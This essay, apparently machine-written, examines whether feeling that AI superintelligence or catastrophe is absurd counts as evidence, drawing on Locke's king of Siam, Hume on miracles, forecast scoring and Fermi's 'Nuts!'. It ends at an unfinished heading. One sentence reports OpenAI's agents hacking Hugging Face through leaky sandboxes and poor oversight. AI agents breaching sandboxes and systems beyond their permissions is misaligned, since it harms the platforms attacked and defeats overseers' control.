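# The absurdity heuristic and human-scale intuitions about intelligence

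## The argument that a feeling of absurdity is no evidence about AI

The absurdity heuristic is the habit of treating a claim's strangeness as a sign that the claim is false. People use it every day, and it usually serves them well. For example, they dismiss a neighbour's report that his car flew him to work without looking into it. In the debate about artificial intelligence, people apply the heuristic to two claims. The capability claim is that machines could become superintelligences, systems that far exceed the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The catastrophe claim is that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Many people who hear either claim feel, before they weigh any argument, that it is too strange to be true. We can call this feeling felt absurdity. The *Superintelligence FAQ*, an introduction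 for lay readers, starts with a definition, and its next question is whether anyone thinks about this in the real world, since it "sounds a lot like science fiction".

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep learning. At a press event in Paris in June 2023, he called the idea that AI gravely threatens humanity "preposterously ridiculous", according to Taylor (2023), in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*. But he accepted the claim about AI's capability, saying in the same talk that there was "no question" machines would eventually outsmart people, though not for many years. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reported that he was still not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, a few months after OpenAI's agents had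 hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He blamed that break-in on leaky sandboxes and poor oversight.

Other sceptics (people who give an AI catastrophe a very low probability) dispute the capability claim instead. The computer scientist Cal Newport wrote in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that nobody knows how to build superintelligent machines or even whether they are possible. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, is a little more careful. In *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, Cerf (2026) suggested that Jordan had long thought the concept of superintelligence absurd. Jordan answered "Not absurd", and then called it a science-fiction term.

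### The argument in steps

Pessimists, who give an AI catastrophe a substantial probability, have a general reply to the feeling that the idea is absurd. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early version of the historical part of this reply in his 2002 essay *Existential Risks*. He argued that people formed their intuitions about danger through long experience of wild animals, hostile tribes, earthquakes, smallpox and world wars, all of which humanity as a whole survived. People may find it hard to take the end of humanity seriously "simply because we have never yet witnessed such disasters". The full argument adds a parallel point about minds.

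1. The felt absurdity of the two claims comes from experience: experience of human minds in the case of the capability claim, and of a stable stretch of history in the case of the catastrophe claim.
2. That experience contains no case of the kind in question. Nobody has met a mind that far exceeds the best humans at nearly everything, and no generation has lived through the end of humanity.
3. A feeling with that source would therefore be about as strong if the claims were true as if they were false.
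4. Whatever is about as probable if a claim is true as if it is false is no evidence about the claim.
5. So felt absurdity is no evidence about either claim.

Philosophers call this a debunking argument, which is an argument that a belief or feeling lacks support because of how it came about. The best-known examples are about morality, where some philosophers hold that evolution gave people certain moral beliefs for reasons unrelated to whether they are true. But Kahane points out in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* that people make this familiar kind of argument about all sorts of subjects. For example, someone might say, "You only think your home town is safe because you grew up there."

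The word "heuristic" already contains half of the charge. In psychology a heuristic is a quick method of judgement that gives good answers in many cases, and a bias is the systematic error that the same method produces in others. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2006), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, takes his example from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. Do more English words begin with R, or have R as their third letter? Most people say the former, because "rope" comes to mind more easily than "park", and they are wrong. Judging frequency by ease of recall works well enough for rainy days and late trains; it fails for third letters. In the same way the absurdity heuristic weeds out a great deal of nonsense, and absurdity bias is the error that results when someone uses it where it does not work. Pessimists think AI is such a place. (Yudkowsky,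 in blog posts of 2007, brought the charge against forecasts of the future generally.)

Steps 3 and 4 depend on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith mentions people with a phobia of flying in a 2023 essay on gut feelings about AI risk. Such a passenger feels dread on nearly every flight, whether or not anything is wrong with the plane, so the ratio is close to one and the dread is almost no evidence about the plane's safety. A smell of burning in the cabin has a high ratio for the claim that the plane is on fire, because it is common on burning planes and rare on sound ones. The same test applies to calm feelings as to fearful ones. According to the debunking argument, felt absurdity about AI is like the passenger's dread, because people are about as likely to feel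 it whether the claim that seems absurd is true or false.

### Two premises that can fail separately

Step 1 packs two premises into one sentence, and a critic may accept either without the other.

The premise about intelligence is that people base their sense of what a mind can do on other people. They therefore see only the human range, the span of performance between the least and the most able people at a task. Pessimists suspect that this range is a small part of what is possible, an idea Yudkowsky expressed as a scale running from the village idiot to Einstein. The premise would lose most of its force if human performance turned out to be near the limit for any mind, because humans would then be a fair sample of what minds can do.

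The premise has also weakened somewhat since Bostrom wrote, when machines that outdid people were few and specialised. Newport mentions AI systems that beat humans at games and drive cars through crowded streets, even though he dismisses superintelligence. LeCun conceded more in Seoul in October 2026, when he said that present AI only replays the knowledge humanity has built up, except in mathematics and software development (박 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). Anyone who uses such systems at work has some experience of non-human ability to draw on. But nobody has met a system that beats the best people at nearly everything, so the premise still holds, though more narrowly than it did twenty years ago.

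The premise about history involves a base rate, which is how often something has happened among cases that someone judges to be similar. Those cases are the reference class. Imagine a family that has lived beside a dammed river for twenty years and has had water in the cellar twice. Its base rate for a flooded cellar is one year in ten, and for water up to the roof it is zero. Yudkowsky cites work by Kates, who found that people on flood plains treat the floods they have recently lived through as an upper limit on the losses worth worrying about. Dams make this worse. Burton and colleagues, whom he also cites, report that after dams and levees made floods rarer, people took fewer precautions, and each flood did so much more damage that the average yearly loss rose. The family should have used many rivers over a long period as its reference class, rather than its own river since the dam went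 up.

Pessimists say humanity's record is like the family's on a larger scale, with many disasters but no final one. This premise can fail too. A thousand years without a roof-high flood would give the family some evidence about its river. A long run of survival may likewise be informative, provided AI belongs with the hazards humanity has survived. LeCun puts AI in a reassuring class when he compares it with the turbojet, which nobody in 1930 could have said how to make safe and which engineers later made very reliable. In Seoul he similarly argued that AI develops gradually and in many fields, so no superpowered system will suddenly appear and rule humanity. These comparisons are open to dispute, but they draw on real cases, and a feeling that the idea is strange does not.

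Because the premises are separate, the argument affects sceptics differently. LeCun already expects machines to outsmart people, and his doubts are about what happens afterwards, so the premise about intelligence doesn't address them. For Newport, that premise could at most remove a reason to think superintelligence is a fairy tale, and he could still find extinction incredible on historical grounds. A pessimist needs both premises to hold in order to remove all the felt absurdity of the catastrophe claim.

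### The step from "no precedent" to "no evidence"

Steps 1 and 2 could both be true without the conclusion following. Carlsmith imagines someone demanding to know the probability that the next president will be a potato. No one has seen a potato in office, but the idea still rightly seems absurd, because people know what potatoes are and what presidents have to do. That knowledge would be quite different in a world where potatoes could govern. Lack of precedent alone therefore does not make a feeling of absurdity worthless as evidence. Step 3 needs a further reason to think that the feeling would arise even if the claim were true.

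One's own death supplies such a reason. Nobody has been through it, and the sense that life simply goes on can be as strong in someone with a month left as in someone with fifty years. Carlsmith concludes that a gut feeling that one won't die is not much evidence about whether one will. AI falls somewhere between the potato and one's own death, and a good part of the disagreement between pessimists and sceptics is about where. The feeling of absurdity is evidence if ordinary knowledge of minds and machines is enough to show that superintelligence could not exist or could not do much harm, but not if that knowledge would be the same in a world thirty years away from superintelligence.

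Carlsmith also offers a little evidence about what changes the feeling of absurdity. When he first heard of AI risk in 2013, he laughed and asked whether it was like the film *I, Robot*. Ten years later he opened a research paper in which 25 AI agents lived in a small simulated town and held a Valentine's Day party, and he felt his gut shift towards the idea that our own world is a simulation. A friend had told him months before that such agents were coming, and he had not doubted it. He learned almost nothing new from the paper, but it included a picture. This is one man's introspection about a related question, but it is what one would expect if gut feelings respond more to vividness than to probability. His conclusion is milder than step 5. He gives his gut less weight than he used to, but still counts it as a signal worth stopping for.

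Step 1 also has a difficulty that pessimists tend to overlook when they make this argument. Everyone has experience of human minds and grew up in a world that did not end, but not everyone finds the claims absurd. Taylor reports that 42% of 119 chief executives surveyed at a Yale summit in 2023 said AI had the potential to destroy humanity within five to ten years, while 58% said this could never happen and they were not worried. Shared experience cannot explain why people differ. A sceptic with LeCun's or Jordan's career could say that his reaction comes from decades of building these systems, as a mechanic's unease about an engine comes from thousands of engines. That would be a better basis for the reaction than the one in step 1. But Hinton and Bengio have much the same training and are now deeply worried, so the training does not reliably produce either feeling.

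### What the argument leaves open

If every step holds, the result is what epistemologists call an undercutting defeater, a reason to stop trusting a piece of evidence rather than a reason to believe the opposite. The standard illustration comes from Pollock, in *Justification and Defeat*. An object looks red, which is normally a good reason to think it is red. Then the observer learns that it stands under red lights, which make even things that aren't red look red. In Matthew McGrath's terms, this discovery undermines the connection between the look and the colour, not the claim about the colour. Kelp writes in *The Nature and Normativity of Defeat* that the question of the object's colour "remains entirely open", because a red object can also stand under a red light.

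The debunking argument removes a reason to doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe, but it gives no reason to expect one. Someone who hears it and jumps from a probability of 1% to 50% makes the same mistake as a person who notices that a red lamp is lighting a table and concludes that the table is white. Yudkowsky, himself a pessimist, included a similar warning with his catalogue of biases. He wrote that whether a machine's intelligence would grow slowly or very fast is a technical question, and that "no amount of psychologizing can tell you the exact slope of that curve".

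Someone who sets aside the feeling of absurdity should still base their beliefs on everything else they know, which is the requirement of total evidence. A juror who learns that a witness was drunk disregards the testimony but still has to weigh the fingerprints and the alibi, and may reach the same verdict. Sceptics about AI have arguments that don't depend on the feeling. LeCun argues that an AI will still run in a data centre with an off switch, and that people who realise a system is unsafe will not build it. Newport holds that superintelligence, if it is possible at all, is many key innovations away, and that scaling up today's language models will not be enough. Jordan finds none of the steps credible in an argument he attributes to Hinton, in which science has worked out how the brain learns, engineers reproduce it in silicon and copy it at will, and the copies pool what they learn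 until growth becomes exponential. Explaining where the feeling of absurdity comes from does not answer these arguments, whether or not they are right, and the pessimists' arguments for expecting catastrophe also have to be judged on their merits.

Arguments and feelings of absurdity are hard to separate completely. In Astral Codex Ten's *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition*, the blogger Scott Alexander, who takes AI risk seriously, defends having mocked Neom, a Saudi plan for a skyscraper as tall as One World Trade Center and as long as Ireland. He could have calculated that the building would cost ten times its budget. But that calculation assumes that the Saudis cannot build ten times more cheaply than anyone else, which in turn assumes that they are not hiding some miraculous construction method. At some point he has to stop and call the next possibility absurd. If all reasoning ends this way,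 nobody can give up the absurdity heuristic altogether, and a debunking argument has to show why the feeling is unreliable on a particular subject.

Alexander sees a problem with his own defence. Someone who rejects evolution because monkeys obviously cannot turn into humans has also stopped at what seems absurd to him, but has stopped too early. Alexander admits that he has no great answer to how people can tell whether they are making this mistake themselves. His first partial remedy is to check how often one's predictions come true. If things a person gives a 1% chance happen a third of the time, that person is calling things absurd too soon.

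## The prince who had never seen ice

Philosophers' standard example of someone dismissing a true report as absurd appears in John Locke's *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* of 1690. A Dutch ambassador told the king of Siam that in cold weather the water in Holland sometimes grew so hard that men walked on it, and that it would even bear an elephant. The king replied that he had believed the ambassador's strange stories until then, because he seemed a sober and fair man, "but now I am sure you lie". In *Hume's Abject Failure*, the philosopher of science John Earman calls the tale possibly apocryphal. He also finds a forerunner in Thomas More, who imagined a man in India who had seen only black people and so thought it against nature for anyone to be white.

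Locke used the king to show that two grounds for belief can conflict. One is how well a claim fits a person's own experience. The other is testimony, which Locke weighed by the number of witnesses, their honesty and skill, and whether anyone contradicts them, among other things. When an Englishman hears that somebody walked across a frozen river in a hard winter, both grounds support the report. Someone born in the tropics has only the testimony to go on, and Locke thought such a person would hardly believe even a witness with a spotless reputation. The king went further than doubting the report, because one strange claim made him sure that a man he had trusted was a liar, and he said so.

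### Why Hume sided with the prince

Sixty years later the example posed a problem for the Scottish philosopher David Hume. In *Of Miracles*, Hume argued that people trust witnesses only because they have found that reports usually match the facts. When a witness reports something very unlike what the hearer has experienced, that experience counts against the hearer's experience that witnesses are usually right, and the report becomes weaker evidence the more unusual the event is. A miracle breaks a law of nature, so all the experience behind that law counts against it. Hume concluded that nobody should believe in a miracle unless it would be even more miraculous for the testimony to be false.

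The same reasoning seems to rule out ice, since the king of Siam's experience was also uniform. Thomas Sherlock, a clergyman defending the resurrection of Jesus, had already argued in 1728 that by such a principle a man from a warm country ought to reject a hundred honest witnesses who tell him that water freezes. Hume ignored the problem in his first edition of 1748. In 1750 he added a paragraph about an "Indian prince" who refused to believe the first reports of frost, and then a long note, which reached the printer too late to go in its proper place.

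Hume wrote that the prince "reasoned justly", because the reports came from a state of nature that he did not know and that was little like anything he did know. He needed very strong testimony, and the first few reports were not strong enough. Hume was judging the prince's reasoning, which could be sound even though he was wrong about ice. Someone who expects better weather in a week of June than in a week of December also reasons justly, even though the June week sometimes turns out worse.

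Hume then tried to distinguish ice from miracles. He wrote that the effects of frost were not contrary to the prince's experience, but were "not conformable to it". An event is contrary to experience if people have observed the same circumstances many times and something else has always happened. It is not conformable if they have never observed those circumstances. On this view, a dead man's return to life is contrary to experience, because people in every age and country have seen the dead stay dead, whereas ice is only not conformable to the prince's experience, because he has never seen water in severe cold.

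Hume explains in the note that no Indian "could have experience that water did not freeze in cold climates". The people of Sumatra have always seen fluid water at home but have never seen water in Muscovy in winter, so they "cannot reasonably be positive" about what it does there. This is an early form of the debunking argument, because after a lifetime of warm water the prince would have found solid water absurd whether or not Russian rivers freeze.

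Hume did, however, think the prince's experience had some value as evidence. He says that freezing goes against analogy, because water turns from liquid to solid at once at the freezing point instead of thickening gradually as it cools. A sensible Indian who had noticed how water behaves as the days get cooler would not have expected this. So the prince had a weak reason to doubt the reports, as well as an unreliable feeling that they were absurd.

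### An excuse that fits every wonder

George Campbell, a minister in Aberdeen who answered the essay in 1762, thought the distinction was empty. Hume's only explanation of why a resurrection is a miracle is that nobody has ever observed one, and the king of Siam could say the same of ice, as far as he knew. Campbell then used Hume's own note against him. Nobody alive had observed nature in the situation where a person with a commission from God orders a corpse to rise, so by the note's reasoning nobody could be positive about the result.

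Campbell used his retort to defend miracles, but it could also defend a perpetual-motion machine, whose inventor can always say that nobody has tried his particular arrangement of magnets. If new circumstances were enough to make past experience irrelevant, no claim could be rejected as too strange, because every claim involves something new. Earman argues more generally that all inductive reasoning moves from observed cases to unobserved ones, which may differ in place, time or temperature. If the prince may not infer from warm water how cold water will behave, we need to know why he may infer from past experience how water will behave tomorrow.

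The natural answer is that temperature affects water and the date does not. But people learn this by investigating, and no general rule about experience could have told the prince in advance. Earman points out that in India, as elsewhere, cooling turns vapour to liquid and hardens molten metal. A prince who thought of the goldsmith's workshop would have had some reason to suspect that water might harden too. This analogy points the opposite way from the one in the note, and Earman warns that people can find analogies on both sides of any fairly complicated case. The distinction between "contrary" and "not conformable" is still useful, but a person who says that conditions are new also has to explain why the new conditions should matter.

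Richard Price, a minister and mathematician who replied in his *Four Dissertations* of 1767, accepted the distinction but applied it to miracles too. He argued that past experience shows what happened on other occasions, so even a miracle is "different from" experience rather than contrary to it. He had arranged the posthumous publication of Thomas Bayes's essay on probability, and he used it to work out how much a uniform record can prove. Suppose a die of unknown make has shown the same face a million times in a row. On Bayes's assumptions, the chance of that face on the next throw is 1,000,001 in 1,000,002, but some other face would still be likely to appear within another 1,600,000 throws. The calculation also assumes that the next throw is with the same die, and the prince had no comparable assurance that a Russian river in January would behave like the water he had seen.

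*The "Indian Prince" in Miracle Arguments of Hume and His Predecessors* (1998) argues that those who defended miracles this way ended up more sceptical than their opponent and undermined their own case. This could happen because a miracle stands out as a sign from God only if people can rely on the ordinary course of nature that it interrupts.

### How far one honest witness should count

Price called the king's unbelief "plainly the effect of ignorance". He compared the king to a common man of Price's own day who hears that experimenters bottle up lightning and discharge it through their friends. The man will probably think whoever told him this is crazy. If he reasoned well, he would remember how little of nature he has seen, expect the rest to contain strange things, and ask how good the testimony was before rejecting it.

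This is good advice, but Price went further and argued that an event's improbability does not in itself weaken an honest witness's testimony. People believe a report of the winning lottery number even though the odds against that number were enormous. Price thought that if a witness who has no wish to deceive is wrong one time in ten, any event he reports has a probability of nine in ten, however unlikely it was beforehand. By that rule, the king should have believed the first trustworthy Dutchman who told him about ice.

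Earman shows that Price was right about lotteries but not in general. A witness who misreads a lottery ticket could report any of thousands of wrong numbers, so he is very unlikely to report number 79 by mistake. The result is different if a ball is drawn from an urn with one white ball and 999 black ones, and a witness who mistakes the colour one time in ten says it was white. In a thousand such draws, he would on average report white correctly 0.9 times and mistakenly 99.9 times, so the probability that the ball was white is only 1 in 112.

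Whether the Dutchman's report is more like the lottery or the urn depends on how often travellers would tell this story if it were false. Price himself gave a reason to suspect the urn when he admitted that people are tempted to deceive others about things that seem marvellous, because they enjoy exciting wonder. Hume mentions how greedily people listen to travellers' accounts of sea monsters and strange men. He also retells Cardinal de Retz's story about the cathedral at Saragossa, where the canons vouched that a doorkeeper had lost a leg and grown it back by rubbing holy oil on the stump. The whole town confirmed it, and the cardinal saw the man standing on two legs.

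If the prince had habitually believed sober foreigners, he would have been right about ice but wrong about the leg and the monsters, so I think his first refusal was quite reasonable.

The prince missed one truth about water by doubting the reports of ice, but he could still learn it by asking more people. The king of Siam had no reason to ask because he was sure the reports were false.

### What should have moved him

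Hume gives an example of testimony that would convince him. If writers in every language agreed that the whole earth was dark for eight days from the first of January 1600, and travellers brought back the same tradition from every country without variation, he says philosophers ought to accept the darkness as certain and look for its causes.

Earman explains with Bayes's theorem why such agreement is so powerful. Let *p* be the probability that a traveller says rivers freeze if they do, and *q* the probability that he says so if they don't. Their ratio *p*/*q* is the likelihood ratio of his report. If *N* travellers are equally reliable, report independently and all say that rivers freeze, then

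odds after the reports = odds before the reports × (*p*/*q*)^*N*

If the prince starts by giving frozen rivers one chance in 10,000, and each traveller is nine times as likely to report them if they exist as if they don't, the probability is still below one in a thousand after one report but about 86% after five. Less reliable witnesses can also convince him, but he needs more of them. If sailors would tell the story 80% of the time when it was true and 60% of the time when it was false, 33 such reports would raise the probability above 50%.

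The calculation works only if the prince starts with a probability above zero, because no number of reports can raise a probability of zero. Earman's main complaint is that Hume's account of induction, taken strictly, treats uniform experience as complete proof and so rules out learning from contrary evidence. Physicists have observed vast numbers of protons and never seen one decay, yet they still pay for experiments to look for it. The reports must also be independent. If all five travellers heard about ice from the same Dutch sailor, the prince has only one report. Earman would not believe in alien abductions even if hundreds of millions of people reported them, because they have all seen the same television programmes, but pieces of a flying saucer would sway him.

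The prince could have checked the Dutchman's claim about ice with a cooling experiment, or by sending a trusted servant on a ship to Holland. The experiment would have tested the claim only if it reached the temperature of a Dutch winter. Because water freezes suddenly, a prince who made a jar of it a few degrees colder each night might have seen nothing but liquid for a week, and become more confident with each trial that the Dutchman had lied.

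People's experience of minds may be like the prince's experience of water, all of it from one climate. But the ambassador was reporting something he had seen, while researchers who warn about superintelligence are forecasting something nobody has seen. Locke put questions of this sort, such as whether other planets have intelligent inhabitants, in a separate class where there can be no testimony and analogy is the only help. When many of these researchers rely on the same arguments, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent travellers. Experiments carry over better, at least for the capability claim, because developers can build more capable systems and measure them, though they cannot test the catastrophe claim by letting the catastrophe happen.

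## How often the verdict "absurd" has been right

The examples of ice and the regrown leg support opposite conclusions, so they don't help much in deciding whether people should reject claims because they sound absurd. That depends on how often such claims are true and how firmly people reject them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks people who reject forecasts as absurd have a terrible record. In his 2007 blog post *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias*, he asked when people can expect the heuristic to fail. For example, nearly every object falls when released, but a helium balloon rises.

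### When the heuristic misleads

Yudkowsky described three circumstances, one of which is when somebody knows the laws behind the appearances. A person who understands why things fall can calculate how fast a helium balloon will rise, and the calculation should override the feeling that rising is absurd. He suspects that many people can't set that feeling aside until they see the balloon go up. His historical example is the radio pioneer Lee de Forest, who was charged with fraud in 1913 for selling shares in a company that he said would soon send the human voice across the Atlantic. His accusers called these statements "absurd and deliberately misleading". Two years later, engineers sent speech by radio from Virginia to Paris.

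The heuristic can also mislead people who have good but more abstract evidence. Suppose several careful studies find that extra spending on medicine has no average effect on people's health. Someone who dismisses them because it seems obvious that medicine cures people is using a feeling to answer a statistical question. The studies may be wrong, but to show that, he would have to find the mistake in them.

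The remaining circumstance matters most for AI. The absurdity heuristic compares a claim with how things usually look, so it works only where things keep looking that way. Yudkowsky argued that they don't keep looking that way over fifty years. His claim is close to the debunking argument's premise about history.

He still thought some things were impossible. He wrote that many events of the twentieth century would have seemed absurd in the nineteenth, but that none broke the law of conservation of energy, which physicists knew in 1850. A reader pointed out in a comment that nuclear reactions do break the law as physicists understood it then, and that physicists kept the law by counting mass as a form of energy. The correction weakens his example a little, but physics still rules out perpetual-motion machines, as it did in 1850.

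Yudkowsky also blamed hindsight bias, the tendency to see past events as more predictable than they were, for leading people to expect a less strange future than the one that arrives. Readers of history see a few causes leading to an outcome and forget that people at the time had many other things to watch and did not foresee it. History can also seem to become steadily more normal. Children learn that most people used to be peasant farmers and that women could not vote, and then that this changed, so they come to expect a future even more normal than the present. As a corrective, he suggested imagining the changes in reverse, so that one's electrical appliances suddenly vanish or one wakes up as a peasant. He thought the real future would feel at least that strange, even if it is better than the present.

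He also suspected that people imagine only one change at a time, and none bigger than the biggest they can remember, much as residents of flood plains expect no flood worse than the worst they remember. Someone in 1900 might have believed a forecast of passenger aircraft, but one that also included antibiotics, television and men on the moon would have sounded absurd.

All of these would explain a bad record, so they are of interest only if the record really is bad.

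### Scoring the verdict

Yudkowsky wrote that over the last few centuries the absurdity heuristic has done "worse than maximum entropy", and that people would have been better off saying "I don't know". A maximum-entropy forecast assumes as little as possible and spreads probability evenly over the outcomes, so it gives a claim that is either true or false a 50% chance of being true.

The usual way to compare forecasts like these is the logarithmic score. Someone who gives a claim probability *p* scores ln *p* if it comes true and ln(1 − *p*) if it does not. All scores are zero or below, and a score nearer zero is better. The coin-flipper scores ln 0.5, or −0.693, every time. Now take someone who gives 1% to every claim that sounds absurd. She scores ln 0.99 = −0.010 on each claim that proves false and ln 0.01 = −4.605 on each one that comes true. If a fraction *f* of the claims come true,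 her average score is

−4.605*f* − 0.010(1 − *f*)

She does as well as the coin-flipper when this equals −0.693, which gives

*f* = (0.693 − 0.010) / (4.605 − 0.010) ≈ 0.149

Under logarithmic scoring, assigning a 1% probability to every absurd-sounding claim scores better than assigning 50%, unless more than about 15% of the claims come true. For any assigned probability *p* below one half, the two approaches score equally when the fraction of claims that come true is ln(2(1 − *p*)) / ln((1 − *p*)/*p*).

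| Probability given to every absurd-sounding claim | Share that must come true before a coin flip does better |
|---|---|
| 10% | 27% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 10% |
| One in a million | 5% |
| Zero | Any at all |

The bottom row is the king of Siam's position. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a single true claim ruins the score of anyone who ruled it out completely. But most people who call something absurd would presumably admit a small chance that they are wrong. They would do worse than a coin flip only if between one in twenty and one in seven of the claims they call absurd were true. That is hard to believe when those claims include every miracle cure, perpetual-motion machine and dated prophecy of the end of the world.

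One reader of Yudkowsky's post made a related calculation that partly supports him. Suppose a forecaster rates ten claims at 1% each and one comes true. She gave that result a probability of 0.01 × 0.99⁹, or about 0.0091. Had she said 10% each time, it would have been 0.1 × 0.9⁹, or about 0.039, which is four times better. The reader concluded that calling something absurd feels safe but risks a heavy penalty. This is right, but a forecaster who said "I don't know" by giving each claim 50% would have given the same result a probability of only 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. The forecaster who said 1% was badly overconfident and still did about nine times better than that.

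One version of Yudkowsky's claim is consistent with the arithmetic. Suppose there are 100 unrelated forecasts for the year 2100, all absurd-sounding, and each has a 3% chance of coming true. Anyone who bets against each of them separately should win about 97 of the bets. But the chance that none of them comes true is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%, so anyone who expects a future with nothing absurd in it will very likely be wrong. People who picture 2100 as the present with slightly better technology are making this mistake about the future as a whole. The dispute over AI, however, is about two particular claims, and the high chance that something absurd-sounding will happen this century is only a slight reason to expect superintelligence.

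Much of the argument under the post came from using "absurd" in two senses. It can mean that a claim lacks surface plausibility, or that the speaker gives it less than one chance in a hundred, or a thousand. A reader who drew this distinction doubted that surface plausibility is no evidence at all, as he took Yudkowsky to be saying, but agreed that a lack of it could never justify such a tiny probability for a long-range forecast. For example, suppose 2% of absurd-sounding forecasts come true and 20% of ordinary-sounding ones do. Sounding absurd would then be a good reason to give a forecast a much lower probability, but one in a million would still be much too low.

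### Famous mistakes are a selected sample

Popular lists of experts who scoffed at the telephone or the aeroplane can make the absurdity heuristic look worse than it is, because people remember the dismissals that turned out to be wrong. Correct dismissals, such as refusing to invest in an engine that ran on water, are rarely collected. One of Yudkowsky's readers quoted the astronomer Carl Sagan, who said that people laughed at Columbus and the Wright brothers, but also at Bozo the Clown. Another agreed with Yudkowsky that things that looked absurd a century ago had since happened, but called them "a highly self-selected sample".

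The only figure anyone offered came from a reader's memory of a list, written in 1900, of technological and social predictions for the twentieth century. The reader thought maybe half had been right, or about as close as the language of the time allowed. If so, forecasters in 1900 knew something about the century ahead. But the figure doesn't measure how often absurd-sounding claims come true, because whoever compiled the list presumably chose predictions they found believable.

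The same difficulty limits what we can learn from scoring old technology forecasts. A researcher who takes every forecast in a book or survey, including the dull ones, avoids the bias of the anthologies and can calculate what share came true by the stated date. That would show whether forecasters of a certain kind did better than chance. To test the absurdity heuristic, though, the researcher also has to know how absurd each forecast seemed when it was made. Readers today can't reliably judge this, because they know which forecasts came true and those no longer sound strange. The record also omits ideas that everyone thought too silly to write down, including any that came true. Many old forecasts are also so vague that a generous judge and a strict one could disagree about whether they came true.

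Even a perfect count of how often the verdict "absurd" has been right would be an average over ideas such as food pills, videophones and moon bases, and applying it to AI would still require an argument that AI belongs in the same reference class. Forecasts of AI progress are a closer match, and researchers have begun to score those. Without a count of past verdicts, the best evidence comes from individual cases where the people who dismissed an idea left a record of what they meant.

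### Moonshine, and Fermi's ten per cent

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the physicist who discovered the atomic nucleus, spoke to the British Association for the Advancement of Science in Leicester. According to *Nature*'s summary, he warned that anyone who hoped to get power from the transmutation of atoms was expecting "the merest moonshine". Writers often cite this as an example of a great scientist failing to see what was coming.

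Rutherford knew that the nucleus held a vast store of energy. According to Science News' *Atomic Anatomy*, he even feared that people might release it before they had learned to live in peace. His "moonshine" remark was about the experiments of the day, in which physicists fired protons from an accelerator at a target. He was right about that method, because very few protons caused a reaction and the machine used far more energy than the reactions released. But he also said he believed people were unlikely ever to control atomic energy enough for it to have commercial value. That prediction covered any method invented later, and his experience with proton beams was hardly any evidence about those.

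Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Berlin that spring, thought of one almost immediately. He had read about the speech in the newspapers and, as he recalled in *Reminiscences* (Szilard, 1968), was thinking it over on a walk through London when he stopped for a red light at Southampton Row. As he crossed the street, it occurred to him that some element might split when it absorbed a neutron and give off two neutrons. Those two could split two more atoms, and so on. After 80 doublings, one neutron would become about a million billion billion, provided the lump of material was big enough to keep too many from escaping.

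Only a year earlier, Szilard himself had thought atomic energy was fantasy. In 1932 he read *The World Set Free*, a novel by H. G. Wells in which atomic bombs destroy the world's major cities. It impressed him, but he regarded it only as fiction. He later couldn't interest other physicists in his own idea. He wanted to test a large mass of beryllium, which was very expensive, and Patrick Blackett told him he would have no luck with "such fantastic ideas" in England, though he might in Russia.

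Blackett was right to be unenthusiastic about beryllium. It cannot sustain a chain reaction, and Szilard suspected otherwise only because a published figure for the mass of helium was wrong. He patented the general idea of a chain reaction and assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. In December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty to suggest withdrawing the patent because he could not make the process work. Within weeks he heard of Otto Hahn's discovery in Berlin that uranium breaks in two when it absorbs a neutron. Szilard saw at once that the fragments should give off neutrons, and he cancelled his letter. It would be hard to call him unreasonable if he had given his own idea a 5% chance of working that December.

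Pessimists about AI have made a parable of what happened next. Szilard asked Isidor Rabi, a physicist at Columbia University, to tell Enrico Fermi that uranium might make a chain reaction and a bomb possible, and that physicists should therefore keep the work secret. Fermi answered, "Nuts!" When Rabi and Szilard went to his office to ask what he meant, he said a chain reaction was a remote possibility. Rabi asked what "remote" meant, and Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent was not remote if it meant they might die of it.

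*When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, tells the story to show that even a leading expert's first intuitions are often a poor guide to drastic change. It asks what physical argument Fermi could have had for "Nuts!" and whether the idea just felt crazy to him. Some readers had suggested in his defense that he might have reasoned from the fact that the earth had never blown up in a natural chain reaction. The supplement answers that engineers can arrange atoms in ways that nature does not, and that people can always find arguments at least this plausible against true claims.

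Szilard's own account of the story fits that lesson less well. Fermi had already thought of the chain reaction on his own and discussed it at a private meeting in Washington before the message reached him, so "Nuts!" was not his first reaction to a strange idea. He may have been reacting to Szilard's confidence or demand for secrecy. Szilard thought they really disagreed about what it meant to be conservative. Fermi thought it meant playing the possibility down, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions.

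When Rabi pressed him, Fermi explained that by "Nuts!" he meant about 10%, roughly the chance of rolling a total of nine with two dice. A listener could have taken the word to mean one in a million. Someone who gives 10% to ideas like Szilard's will score better than someone who always says 50%, unless more than about a quarter of the ideas work, so one success does not show that Fermi was badly calibrated. His word was much less accurate than his probability. A pessimist who hears that AI catastrophe is absurd could reasonably ask, as Rabi did, what probability the speaker has in mind.

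The physicists also needed little time or money to find out whether Fermi was too cautious. Szilard borrowed $2,000 from a friend and rented a gram of radium, and on 3 March 1939 he and Walter Zinn saw the neutrons in one afternoon. Fermi found them too, with a different experiment. That summer the physicist George Placzek told them that their next plan, a mixture of uranium and water, would not work, and suggested helium instead of water. Fermi thought this impractical and therefore funny, and called it "Placzek's helium" from then on. Szilard did not much like helium either, but he took Placzek's objection to water seriously and began to calculate with graphite instead. The Chicago reactor, which Herbert Anderson helped build under Fermi's direction, also used graphite, and it produced the first self-sustaining chain reaction on 2 December 1942.

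### A city 170 kilometres long

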